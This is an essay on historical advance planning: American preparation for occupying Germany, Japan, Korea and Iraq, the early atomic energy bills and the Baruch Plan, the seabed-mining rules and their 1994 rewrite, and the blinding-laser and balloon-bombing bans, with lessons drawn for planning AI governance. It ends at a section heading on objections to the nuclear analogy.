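American officials spent years preparing to occupy Germany and Japan, and people now remember both occupations as successes. The preparation may not explain their success, because both countries were also industrial societies that had lost a total war, and both soon wanted American protection from the Soviet Union. To separate the effect of planning from the effects of these conditions, a historian also needs to study occupations that failed and occupations that nobody had prepared much for.

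SIGIR's *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history of the rebuilding of Iraq by the US Special Inspector General who audited it, counts sixteen countries where the United States tried to establish democratic institutions over the previous century. Only four of them, West Germany, Japan, Panama and Grenada, were still democratic ten years after American forces stopped taking an active part in government. Germany and Japan were probably the best prepared of the sixteen. If preparation made no difference, the chance that both would be among the four successes is 4/16 × 3/15, or one in twenty. This is weaker evidence for planning than the figure suggests, because the two cases aren't independent. The same government occupied both countries after the same war. Panama succeeded even though the American plan for restoring civil government there was still awaiting approval when troops invaded in December 1989.

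In *A Separate Peace*, Barnes (2020) argues for comparing Japan with Iraq despite obvious differences. Japan had a parliament, complex institutions and an emperor who publicly surrendered. Iraq had religious and ethnic divisions and a ruler who was missing for the first nine months, so Iraqis who helped the occupiers risked his return. But in both cases rival agencies planned in secret with help from outside experts, and the planners misjudged what they would find. The Americans expected armed resistance in Japan and met almost none. In Iraq they expected a grateful population and working ministries.

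### The Future of Iraq Project

The State Department began planning for a new Iraqi government in October 2001, according to Hassen's introduction to the declassified papers, *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project* (2006). Thomas Warrick, a department official, ran the project and brought together more than 200 Iraqi lawyers, engineers, doctors and other experts, most of them exiles. He set up 17 working groups, of which 14 met. They held 33 meetings between July 2002 and early April 2003, by which time the invasion was under way, and produced 13 volumes totalling about 1,200 pages.

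The volumes were very uneven. The group on transitional justice wrote more than 200 pages and drafted laws for trying Saddam Hussein and his associates. The volume on education had six pages. The group on public health met for two days, and the one on refugees never met.

Some warnings were very good. The lawyers wrote that the period just after the regime fell might give criminals a chance to kill, plunder and loot. The group on democratic principles wanted to remove the ruling Baath Party from Iraqi life but keep the administration, and feared that soldiers without work could destabilise the country. Others said that restoring electricity quickly would affect how Iraqis saw the occupiers. Officials recorded that many participants at a September 2002 meeting thought the United States should prepare to stay for five to ten years.

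The project was much weaker on who would do what. One paper proposed a "Sovereignty Council" of three to five people to oversee the transition, but somebody crossed out the suggested members, and the paper concludes that it was too soon to name candidates. SIGIR judges that the reports contained facts and analysis that could inform an operational plan but were not themselves such a plan. Turning a warning about looting into a plan, for example, requires listing the buildings that need guards and finding soldiers to guard them.

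Treasury officials nevertheless drew on the work for their plans to prevent a monetary collapse and pay Iraqi public employees with seized Iraqi assets. Two exiles from the group on democratic principles, Feisal Istrabadi and Salem Chalabi, became lead drafters of Iraq's interim constitution in 2004. Borton and Fearey had similarly carried their wartime work into the occupation of Japan.

### Eight weeks to prepare

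Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, expected to hand power to Iraqis within months, whereas many State Department officials expected the occupation to last years. According to the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, the US government had not settled this disagreement when the invasion began.

In October 2002 Rumsfeld ordered his staff to set up an office to plan the civil administration of Iraq, but cancelled the order a few days later. President Bush had decided against highly visible preparations for the aftermath while diplomats were still trying to avoid a war. The same concern is a serious obstacle to many kinds of advance planning, because a government that prepares openly for an event may seem to be giving up on preventing it.

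On 20 January 2003 Bush finally put the Pentagon in charge of postwar Iraq through a new Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance. Its head, Jay Garner, was a retired general who had run relief operations in northern Iraq in 1991. The war began 56 days after he and his staff moved into their empty offices. Garner found no master plan, and he learned only by chance that another Pentagon office had been working on the same problem.

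In February Garner brought the agencies together for a two-day rehearsal. The participants put security at the top of their list of "showstoppers" because the planned force was too small to secure the major cities. A former police officer from the Justice Department proposed sending 5,000 international police advisers, but nobody arranged it. Garner also noticed that Warrick, whose project he had never heard of, asked good questions. He hired Warrick immediately, but Rumsfeld soon made Garner remove him.

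Planning for a humanitarian disaster went much better. The officials responsible had the president's support, and they authorised up to $200 million for the World Food Program to survey roads, find warehouses and position supplies. But the mass flight and hunger they had prepared for did not follow the invasion. SIGIR points out that the government planned for the worst humanitarian case but the best reconstruction case.

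The reconstruction plan assumed that Iraq's ministries would keep working. Looters wrecked nearly all of them, and only the Oil Ministry, which troops guarded from the start, escaped serious damage. Prewar planners expected a $2.4 billion programme, and the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction testified that it grew to twenty-five times that amount. The United States Institute of Peace (2005) sensibly concluded that such planning should cover several contingencies, including the collapse of the state. Planners for Iraq had considered collapse, but the people who set troop levels and budgets had not provided for it.

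### The orders of May 2003

Ten days before the invasion, a National Security Council official recommended that Bush remove only the top layer of the Baath Party, so that Iraq would keep its administrators. Bush agreed. The same day, he approved Garner's proposal to put Iraqi soldiers to work on reconstruction, and two days later the Pentagon told him that the army would not be demobilised.

L. Paul Bremer, a former ambassador, arrived in Baghdad on 12 May as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, which replaced Garner's office. On 16 May he signed an order that banned the party's four highest ranks from public employment. It also dismissed full party members from the top three levels of management at ministries, hospitals, universities and state companies. American intelligence estimated that banning the top four ranks would affect about 20,000 people. Garner and the CIA's station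 chief asked Bremer to soften the order, but he said he had his instructions.

A week later Bremer dissolved the army, the Defense Ministry and several security agencies, putting some 500,000 men out of work. Secretary of State Colin Powell first heard about the order at a meeting the day before. Soldiers demonstrated, some of the protests turned into deadly riots, and Bremer then agreed to pay the soldiers. General David Petraeus, who then commanded a division in Mosul, later said the order had created tens or even hundreds of thousands of enemies.

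Those involved disagree about whether the earlier plan for the army still fitted the situation. Walter Slocombe, the adviser who drafted the order, said that the army had already dissolved itself and that Kurdish and Shia leaders objected to bringing it back. American commanders replied that the soldiers had gone home to wait for instructions, and that American brigades across the country had begun to re-form Iraqi units through those units' officers. The commanders' evidence seems stronger because they describe work they were already doing, but nobody knows whether a recalled army would have been loyal.

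Officials abandoned the light purge within ten weeks, though the case for it had not changed since March. This complicates the earlier argument that a plan should be easy to drop, because officials may also drop a plan that fits. The formula in the discussion of detail gave the easy-to-drop plan a net value of +1.6, on the assumption that officials always follow a plan that fits. If they follow it only half the time, the expected gain falls from 20 to 10 and the net value falls to −1.4. Drafters therefore have to persuade officials to keep a plan that fits, as well as let them discard one that doesn't.

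Bremer's own orders were harder to undo. He turned the purge over to Iraqi politicians, and in November 2003 Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile, became the first chairman of the national commission that ran it. When Bremer tried to relax the policy in April 2004, he no longer controlled it. In 2010, long after the Authority closed, a successor to the commission barred about 500 candidates from a parliamentary election.

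### An ignored plan or a shelf of studies

Many accounts treat the Future of Iraq Project as a good plan that the Pentagon threw away. The Foreign Service Journal (2004), a magazine for American diplomats, reported that the Pentagon discarded both the work and the people, so Garner had to start more or less from scratch. The publisher of *Guiding Principles for U.S. Post-Conflict Policy in Iraq*, a report by outside experts (Djerejian, Wisner and colleagues) written several months before the war, says that the administration ignored its recommendations too. Both sources have a stake in this account. *After Saddam* (Bensahel 2008), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, is more neutral. According to RAND's summary, many agencies foresaw postwar problems and suggested responses, some of them prescient, but these ideas did not enter the planning.

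Other officials thought no plan had been ignored, because they did not consider the study a plan. Hassen quotes David Kay, who later led the search for Iraqi weapons, as saying that nobody could have handed the volumes to a task force to implement. Paul Hughes, a colonel on Garner's staff, found useful background in them but thought they had no chance of influencing events. After Baghdad fell, however, a senior official there called the study "our bible".

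The project's timing and format support the sceptics. Several groups were still meeting in 2003, too late to affect decisions about the invasion. Warrick briefed the White House's planning group shortly before the war but did not ask it to decide anything. He produced a usable edited volume only after the fighting had started. SIGIR also found that neither Powell nor his deputy had used the reports to press for more detailed planning, so the project lacked a powerful patron even in its own department.

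Hindsight also makes the project look more accurate than it was. Readers who know about the looting and the insurgency can easily find warnings of both in its 1,200 pages. But the project also called oil policy the most promising policy for the day after, and three years later oil output was at its lowest since the invasion.

Still, a better document might have changed little, because those in charge already knew the dangers. In October 2002 Rumsfeld and his senior colleagues listed 29 things that could go wrong, including sectarian fighting, a long and costly occupation, and a failure to find weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld showed the list to the president. An Army War College team went much further than Warrick's groups and listed 135 tasks for the occupiers in 21 categories. It published them seven weeks before the invasion, after Pentagon and State Department officials reviewed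 its interim findings.

The Army study is the best evidence against blaming the failure on the lack of operational detail in Warrick's project. The planners for Iraq had no decision about what kind of occupation to plan for, and no office with the authority to give their work to commanders as orders. A Treasury official quoted by Barnes said there had been "lots of plans", made at different times by different agencies. Nobody could have executed the project's studies as written, but they could have been the basis of a plan if Garner had received them a year earlier, along with the people who wrote them.

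### Korea and the 38th parallel

American planners gave far less attention to Korea, a Japanese colony since 1910, than to Japan. In 1943 the Allies had promised Korea independence "in due course", and Roosevelt favoured a long international trusteeship, but the Allies had not agreed on who would occupy which part.

On the night of 10 August 1945, with Japan about to surrender and Soviet troops entering Korea from the north, the War Department urgently needed a line to divide Korea between American and Soviet forces. It asked two colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, to choose one. They had about half an hour and a small map. They wanted Seoul on the American side and could find no natural boundary just north of it, so they chose the 38th parallel. Rusk later wrote that they did not know then that Russia and Japan had once discussed dividing Korea along the same line.

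The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the 38th parallel into General Order No. 1, which specified whom Japanese forces across Asia were to surrender to. Truman approved the order on 17 August, and Japan's high command issued it on 2 September. In Korea, Japanese troops north of the line were to surrender to the Soviet commander and those south of it to the Americans. The order used the line only to divide up the surrender and included no plan for governing Korea.

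General John Hodge landed in Korea with the American occupation force on 8 September 1945 and received his first full policy directive a month later. At first he kept Japanese colonial officials in their posts, but Korean outrage soon forced him to dismiss the officials. The Americans and Soviets never agreed on a joint government. Two rival states emerged in 1948, the North invaded the South in 1950, and the 1953 armistice line still runs close to the 38th parallel.

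The line that two colonels chose in half an hour has therefore constrained Koreans for longer than the zones that the European Advisory Commission spent months planning constrained Germans. Korea is a difficult case for anyone who opposes advance plans because they constrain later decisions. Somebody had to draw a line that night, and without a plan the choice fell to the colonels, who had no time to consult a Korea specialist.

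General Order No. 1 also divided Indochina, at the 16th parallel, between Chinese forces in the north and a British-led command in the south. Both handed over to France within about a year, and the line disappeared. When diplomats divided Vietnam in 1954, they used a different parallel. This suggests that lock-in depended more on whether rival powers stayed and built governments on each side of a line than on how carefully anyone had drawn it.

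| Occupation | Preparation | What surprised the occupiers | A decision that proved hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | About three years | Local administration collapsed | Zones, which a commission settled before the surrender |
| Japan | About three years | Japan surrendered before an invasion, with its government intact | A constitution that Americans drafted in nine days, using a plan |
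| Korea | Very little | Koreans would not accept Japanese officials | A line that two colonels chose in half an hour |
| Iraq | Under 18 months, in rival agencies | Ministries collapsed and looters stripped them | A purge that went further than the president had approved |

Occupiers met a major surprise in all four countries, even where they had prepared for three years. Both long planning and hurried improvisation led to decisions that were hard to reverse.

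### What the cross-country studies measured

In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), the political scientist David Edelstein examined about two dozen completed military occupations since 1815 and counted only seven as successes. He judged success by whether the occupier achieved its aims, above all ensuring that the territory would not threaten it later, and at what cost. He found that occupations usually need a long time to succeed, but that a long stay provokes nationalist resistance and exhausts the occupier's patience.

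Edelstein argues that people tolerate a long occupation when they recognise that they need it, when they and the occupier fear a common outside threat, and when the occupier can credibly promise to leave. West Germans and Japanese had seen their countries destroyed and feared the Soviet Union. Iraqis did not all share an outside threat with the Americans, and many doubted that the Americans would leave.

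In *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003), James Dobbins and colleagues at RAND compared seven American-led operations, in Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. For each, they looked at the troops, money and time that went in and at results such as casualties, elections and economic growth. They concluded that the most important factor under the occupier's control was the level of effort, and that an enduring transition to democracy takes at least five years.

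Troop density cannot explain the difference between the occupations of Japan and Iraq. The American commander recommended invading Iraq, which had around 27 million people, with 160,000 combat soldiers, or about six for every thousand inhabitants. Japan had only about five foreign soldiers per thousand. Kosovo had about 20, a rate that would have required about 540,000 soldiers in Iraq. Japan's own police and ministries were keeping order, while Iraq's had collapsed.

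Barnes notes that in May 2003 Bremer sent Rumsfeld a RAND study on postwar governance with a summary of its lessons. Bremer later said that the study was a draft of this comparison and that Rumsfeld never replied.

Neither Edelstein nor Dobbins recorded when an occupier started to prepare, how detailed its plans were, or whether its commanders used them, so their results cannot show whether planning helps. The results do suggest that conditions no planner controls, such as a shared enemy, account for a good part of the outcome. Admirers of the planners for Germany and Japan probably credit them with some success that was due to such conditions.

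Even if these datasets recorded planning, its effect would be hard to estimate. Governments tend to plan longest for the occupations they care about most, and they also send more troops and money to those. Planning may also work through the factors that RAND measured. If good planning leads a government to send enough soldiers, a researcher who compares only occupations with equal numbers of soldiers will miss that benefit. There are also too few cases. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten examples of the rarer outcome for each factor studied, and Edelstein has seven successes in nearly two centuries.

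### Iraq as a lesson for AI policy

A recent online forum essay draws a lesson for AI from the decision to invade Iraq, though its author claims no expertise in the subject. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the people around Bush who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein were one faction among several. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they made hostile states and terrible weapons much more frightening, and that faction came to dominate. The public had not been calling for an invasion until the administration began arguing for one.

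The author thinks an AI disaster short of human extinction could work in the same way. For example, if a terrorist used AI to kill many people, power might pass to those who mainly fear that AI systems will take control, even though the attack was a different kind of event. The measures that followed could be much more drastic than anything now under discussion, and the faction adopting them might choose the wrong ones or carry them out terribly.

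The Iraq case corrects Friedman's picture of a crisis, in which the ideas that are lying around succeed. Advocates had been calling for regime change in Iraq since 1997, so their aim was ready when the attacks of September 2001 opened a policy window. They had no comparable programme for governing Iraq, and the government did not agree on one in the eighteen months between the attacks and the invasion. A faction can evidently win power with only an aim and leave the details until it is too late to settle them. The analogy is imperfect, because the government chose when to invade Iraq but probably could not choose when an AI disaster happened.

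Readers who commented on the essay called for clear advance plans for governing AI after such a warning. They complained that very little good work existed and suggested persuading funders to pay for more. One thought the work should be based at a prestigious institution, and another wanted to keep it from being sidelined as the Future of Iraq Project was. Prestige would probably not be enough to prevent that, because Warrick's project already had the State Department's backing. He would also have needed a post in the office that was going to run Iraq, and a superior willing to fight Rumsfeld to keep him there.

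## Rules written early for atomic energy, seabed mining and blinding lasers

People who write rules for a new technology have to guess what it will do, with fewer precedents than the occupation planners had. American scientists and officials made such guesses about atomic energy before and just after the first bomb. In 1982 most of the world's governments adopted rules for mining the deep seabed, an industry that has yet to begin commercial production. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had put them into general use.

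### The scientists' warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his fears about the bomb to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum that July, he warned of a postwar arms race and called for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he gave no details of stages, inspection or what would happen to existing weapons. Roosevelt came away from their meeting wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr thought he had made an impression on him.

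In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, warned in 1944 and 1945 that no "atomic secret" could be kept for long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

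From late 1945, Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Part of his confidence came from a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, so hardly anybody could check his reasoning. Truman believed him. Several people knew enough about the technology to predict the arms race, though Collingridge thought people seldom know enough about a technology to control it early. Secrecy rules stopped those who predicted the race from arguing with Groves on equal terms.

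### A bill drafted before Hiroshima

American officials had drafted a law for atomic energy before the public knew that the bomb existed. The minutes of the Interim Committee (1945), which advised Truman on the bomb, record a discussion of the draft on 19 July, three days after the first test explosion. William Marbury, a lawyer, had written it with Brigadier General Kenneth Royall.

The committee's acting chairman asked members to keep to general principles, but they agreed that the administrator of a new Commission on Atomic Energy should earn about $15,000 a year and his deputy $12,000. They wanted the commission to define a quantity of material below which universities could experiment freely, and one member suggested measuring it by the energy released. At the same meeting, Bush and Conant presented a memorandum on international control through the United Nations, but the committee put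 it off until after the Potsdam conference. Marbury thought the bill need not mention international agreements.

The draft gave four of the commission's nine seats to Army and Navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians, but Royall argued that strong military representation would make Congress act sooner, a prediction that proved wrong.

Truman urged Congress to pass the resulting May–Johnson bill on 3 October 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the federal agencies concerned had approved it, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that the Bureau of the Budget and other agencies had not. Representative Andrew May, its House sponsor, at first allowed one day of hearings. Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, found the bill acceptable with some misgivings. Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge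 objected to it because they feared that military officers would fill the top posts and that secrecy would stifle research. The penalties for revealing information were severe, with a maximum prison term of five years according to the National WWII Museum and ten according to Garisto (2021) in *December 1945*.

The scientists lobbied Congress, won a second day of hearings and persuaded much of the public. Truman withdrew his support. A Senate committee then spent most of November and December learning about atomic physics, and its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a different bill on 20 December. Truman wrote to him on 1 February 1946 that the hearings had helped people see the problems such a law must address (Truman Library, 1946). According to Atomic Archive, the Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

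The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five full-time civilians to control the production of weapons and fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs). Military officers got a liaison committee. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, negotiation and drafting took nearly a year. The 1945 bill contributed a powerful commission and government control of materials. It also gave critics a definite text to attack, which probably made the debate better informed. Being ready first did not help the bill pass, and Congress chose a law that its members had worked out in public after the bomb already existed.

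The new law soon imposed restrictions that its drafters regretted. It cut Britain off from American weapons research, although Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill that the wartime partnership would continue. Congress did not know about that agreement. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after two rounds of amendments. The law also gave the government a monopoly on reactors, which Congress had to end in 1954 so that private companies could build nuclear power stations.

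### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

The plan for international control of atomic energy came later. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, finished the most detailed American proposal in March.

The consultants believed that inspection was not enough. A country that ran its own uranium plants could quickly switch from power to bombs, and inspectors might notice too late. So they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material. Countries could still run power stations with fuel from the Authority, which would license and inspect the stations. Anybody else found operating a uranium mine would already be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to prove what the uranium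 was for. The Authority would also do weapons research to keep ahead of cheats.

The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single power would have them all if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

Under the plan, countries could run their own power stations only if the fuel was hard to turn into bombs. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" the fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which chemists could not separate out. Groves and some scientists soon attacked this idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on it misguided. It never worked well for plutonium, but a weaker version survived for uranium, since most power stations today use fuel that would need much more enrichment before it could explode. The consultants had admitted that a country could undo the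 process with enough effort, and that somebody would have to keep reconsidering which activities were safe and which were dangerous. They did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or what would happen to those it had.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch did not want to be a mere messenger, so he made changes to it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with his own plan.

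| Question | Acheson–Lilienthal, March | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs mines and refineries? | The international authority | Mostly private industry, under licence or inspection | Each country |
| What happens first? | Countries share information in stages | A survey of resources, including Soviet uranium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At the end, with no date | At the end, with no date | Within three months |
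| What happens to violators? | Other countries get an early warning and decide | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish them, and the veto stays |

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment. Baruch's version added automatic punishment and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. His critics thought the veto was irrelevant, since a serious violation would lead to a threat of war whatever the voting rules. Who had to act first mattered more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviets had only two cards to play, their uranium deposits and their scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

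In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last and saw little to gain by giving it up. After August 1945 Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have stopped.

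Some people who write about AI draw a different lesson, that the scientists lost their chance because they had no concrete proposal in August 1945, when the public was most alarmed. The dates partly support this view. The first detailed plan appeared seven months after Hiroshima, and a Soviet spy scandal that broke in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. An earlier plan might well have been better received in Washington, but it is much harder to see how it would have changed Stalin's mind.

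Because the report was ready in March, the United States could present a serious proposal by June. The report also gave Baruch a plan to alter, and he kept most of the design but changed the provisions that determined whether the Soviet Union could accept it. The scientists who had worked out the details had no say in the changes. Advocates of war later used the plan too. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept it or have its atomic plants bombed.

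Several of the ideas came back in weaker forms. In 1953 President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal called for an international body to hold nuclear materials and share them for peaceful uses (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but countries kept their own nuclear plants, and the agency's main task became inspection, which Oppenheimer's group had thought inadequate. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, its inspectors checked most of the world's civilian nuclear material. Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, though President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 would have them by the 1970s. Since 2019 the agency has also owned a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

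The 1946 report's influence on these bodies is hard to establish, since later officials faced similar problems and might have found similar answers without it. But they did go back to the history. In 1972, as American negotiators prepared for a second round of talks on strategic arms, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan*, whose sponsors hoped the negotiators would learn from why Baruch had failed.

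### Seabed mining

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific, four to six kilometres down. In the 1960s some mining engineers expected that companies would soon collect them at a profit. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed making the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind before the richest countries divided it up. Mining companies ran tests at sea in the 1970s. Part of the evidence that an industry was coming was the *Glomar Explorer*, the decade's most famous mining ship, but its mining mission was a cover story for a CIA operation to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

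Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982. Part XI set up the International Seabed Authority, which would license mining, and the Enterprise, an international mining company. A private company that wanted a site had to propose two of roughly equal value, and the Authority would reserve one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, the private company had to supply its own technology on fair commercial terms. That duty ran until ten years after the Enterprise began production. The private company also owed $1 million a year from the day it signed its contract.

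Countries with mines on land, such as Canada and Zambia, feared a flood of cheap metal. Article 151 therefore limited seabed production for up to 25 years with a formula based on nickel. If N is the trend in world nickel consumption and p is the first year of commercial seabed production, the ceiling in a later year y is:

Ceiling = [N(p − 1) − N(p − 6)] + 0.6 × [N(y) − N(p − 1)]

Seabed miners could thus supply as much as demand had grown in the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth afterwards. If consumption was 600,000 tonnes at the start of those five years and grew by 3% a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 108,000 tonnes, of which the negotiators reserved 38,000 for the Enterprise.

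Nobody has been able to use the formula, because commercial production has never begun. Nickel prices fell in the 1980s, new deposits on land were cheaper to mine, and the companies stopped most of their work. The Convention also provided for a conference to review the whole system 15 years after commercial production began. The drafters had recognised that they might be wrong, but they tied the review to the start of production, which they had wrongly predicted. A review at a fixed date would have come due in the 1990s whether or not anybody was mining.

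The industrial countries objected before any review took place. President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention. His administration objected to the production limits, the forced transfer of technology, and a rule that let three-quarters of the members amend the system for everyone. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign, while others signed but held off ratifying. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission spent about a decade drafting regulations to implement Part XI.

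The UN secretary-general opened informal talks in 1990. By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, so it was due to enter into force a year later. Nearly all of the sixty were developing countries, and most of the governments that could pay for the Convention had not joined. The deadline helped produce an agreement in July 1994, which formally only implemented Part XI but prevails wherever the two texts conflict.

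| Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| A ceiling on production | Dropped in favour of ordinary trade rules |
| Compulsory transfer of technology | Dropped, and the Enterprise must use the market or joint ventures |
| An Enterprise with a first mine that members help to pay for | No duty to pay, and the Enterprise must begin with joint ventures |
| An annual fee of $1 million before production | Dropped |
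| A review 15 years after mining begins | Dropped, and members may review the system at any time |
| One of every two sites reserved | Kept |
| An international authority that licenses mining | Kept, with votes arranged to protect the industrial countries |

The economic details failed, but the institution survived. Changing so much of a treaty is normally very hard, but almost nobody had come to depend on Part XI by 1994. No company was mining, no country had received any technology, and the Enterprise had no staff or ships. By contrast, several million Japanese farmers had an interest in keeping the land reform of the 1940s. Opinion had also moved towards free markets in many of the countries that had pressed for central control of seabed mining in the 1970s.

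Negotiators added a deadline to the agreement. If a member state gives notice that a company it sponsors intends to apply for a mining contract, the Authority has two years to finish its regulations, after which it must consider the application even without them. Nauru, a Pacific island state, gave notice in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023, and in 2026 the Authority still has no complete mining code. Its members disagree about royalties, environmental limits and liability for damage, and about forty countries want a pause or moratorium.

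The site that Nauru sponsors lies in an area reserved for developing countries under the 1982 system. Reserved areas are one of the few original details that anyone has used. The drafters imagined that the Enterprise or a developing country would do the mining, but here a foreign company works through a very small state.

The United States has meanwhile turned to its own law, which Congress passed in 1980 to license American seabed miners until a treaty came into force for the country. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued a few exploration licences under it in 1984, but the law then attracted little attention for four decades. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the law, including for the international seabed. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within a week. In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule that lets companies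 apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single process.

The Authority's secretary-general and many governments, including China's, say that no country may license mining there on its own. The United States replies that it never joined the Convention. The 1980 law is an example of what Friedman described, an old measure that was available when a president wanted it. It was meant as a stopgap, but Congress gave it no expiry date.

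### Blinding lasers and exploding balloons

By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that a similar device might burn the retina of anyone who looked towards it. Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross then convened doctors and weapons experts, who worked out what injuries such a device would cause. By 1995 China had offered a portable blinding laser for sale and the US Army was developing another. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's weapon that October, as governments meeting in Vienna agreed on a ban.

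The ban is the fourth protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, whether this is their only combat function or one of several. It defines serious disability as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes on an ordinary eye test. It does not cover incidental blindness from lasers used for other military purposes, including against optical equipment, though governments must take precautions to avoid it. It also does not ban research or possession.

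The protocol on blinding lasers took effect in 1998, and more than a hundred states have joined. It has survived in large part because it is limited, letting armies keep their rangefinders, guidance systems and weaker lasers that dazzle people temporarily. The drafters defined the banned weapon by its purpose and the injury it causes, without mentioning power or wavelength, so engineers could not make the rule obsolete by building a different kind of laser. Every army also had a reason to support the ban, because an enemy could blind its own soldiers.

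The ban had so many exceptions that it may have prevented very little. A blinded soldier needs years of care, but a rifle could already stop him at a similar distance, so generals may not have wanted the weapon much. Nobody can tell how many armies would have bought it without the protocol, but two governments had paid for working devices, which suggests there was some demand.

In 1899, the first Hague Peace Conference made a superficially similar rule, a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". Some delegates had wanted the ban to be permanent. William Crozier, an American officer, argued that bombing from balloons was then cruel because it was so inaccurate, but that later aircraft might strike precisely and shorten a war. He wanted governments to decide again when they knew more.

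Crozier was right that the technology would change, and the ban's general wording covered aeroplanes before the Wright brothers flew one in December 1903. The ban expired in September 1905, as armies were beginning to take aircraft seriously. A second conference in 1907 renewed it until the end of a third, which the First World War prevented from meeting, but France, Germany and Russia would not sign. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911.

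This result complicates the case for sunset clauses. The time limit made the ban easy to accept in 1899 and avoided locking anyone in, but it also required governments to agree again just when they had more to lose by agreeing. A permanent ban might not have survived the war either, but a government that wanted to bomb cities would at least have had to renounce it openly.

### Comparing the cases

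| Case | Breadth | Cost to powerful states | Ease of revision | Technical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Johnson bill | All atomic research and materials | Low for the government, high for scientists | Easy, since it was only a bill | Good on the danger | Replaced before it passed |
| Baruch Plan | An entire industry and its weapons | Very high | Hard once in force | Right about an arms race, too hopeful about safe fuel | Never adopted |
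| Part XI | An entire industry | High for states with mining companies | Hard on paper, possible in practice | Badly wrong about timing | Rewritten before use |
| Blinding-laser protocol | One purpose of one weapon | Low | States can amend it or add protocols | Right that the weapon was feasible | Still in force |
| Balloon declaration | One method of attack | Low in 1899, high by 1907 | Expired by itself | Deliberately left open | Lapsed as aircraft improved |

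The ban on blinding lasers was the only one of these early rules that lasted as written. It was narrow and technically sound, and it required powerful states to give up little, so its survival doesn't show which of these qualities mattered. The failure of Part XI, which covered seabed mining, is also hard to trace to one cause. If nickel prices had soared and companies had been eager to mine, the Reagan administration would probably have fought the production limits even harder, so a better forecast might not have saved them.

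The scientists accurately predicted an arms race, but international control was still not adopted, so good foresight is not sufficient. The balloon declaration was as narrow in 1907 as it had been in 1899, but it lost support when bombing became useful. This suggests that how much a rule asks governments to give up matters more than how broad it is. The Outer Space Treaty is consistent with this, since it is very broad but asked governments to give up little that they could do in 1967. With so few cases, all of them famous, this is only a reasonable guess.

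### Objections to the nuclear analogy

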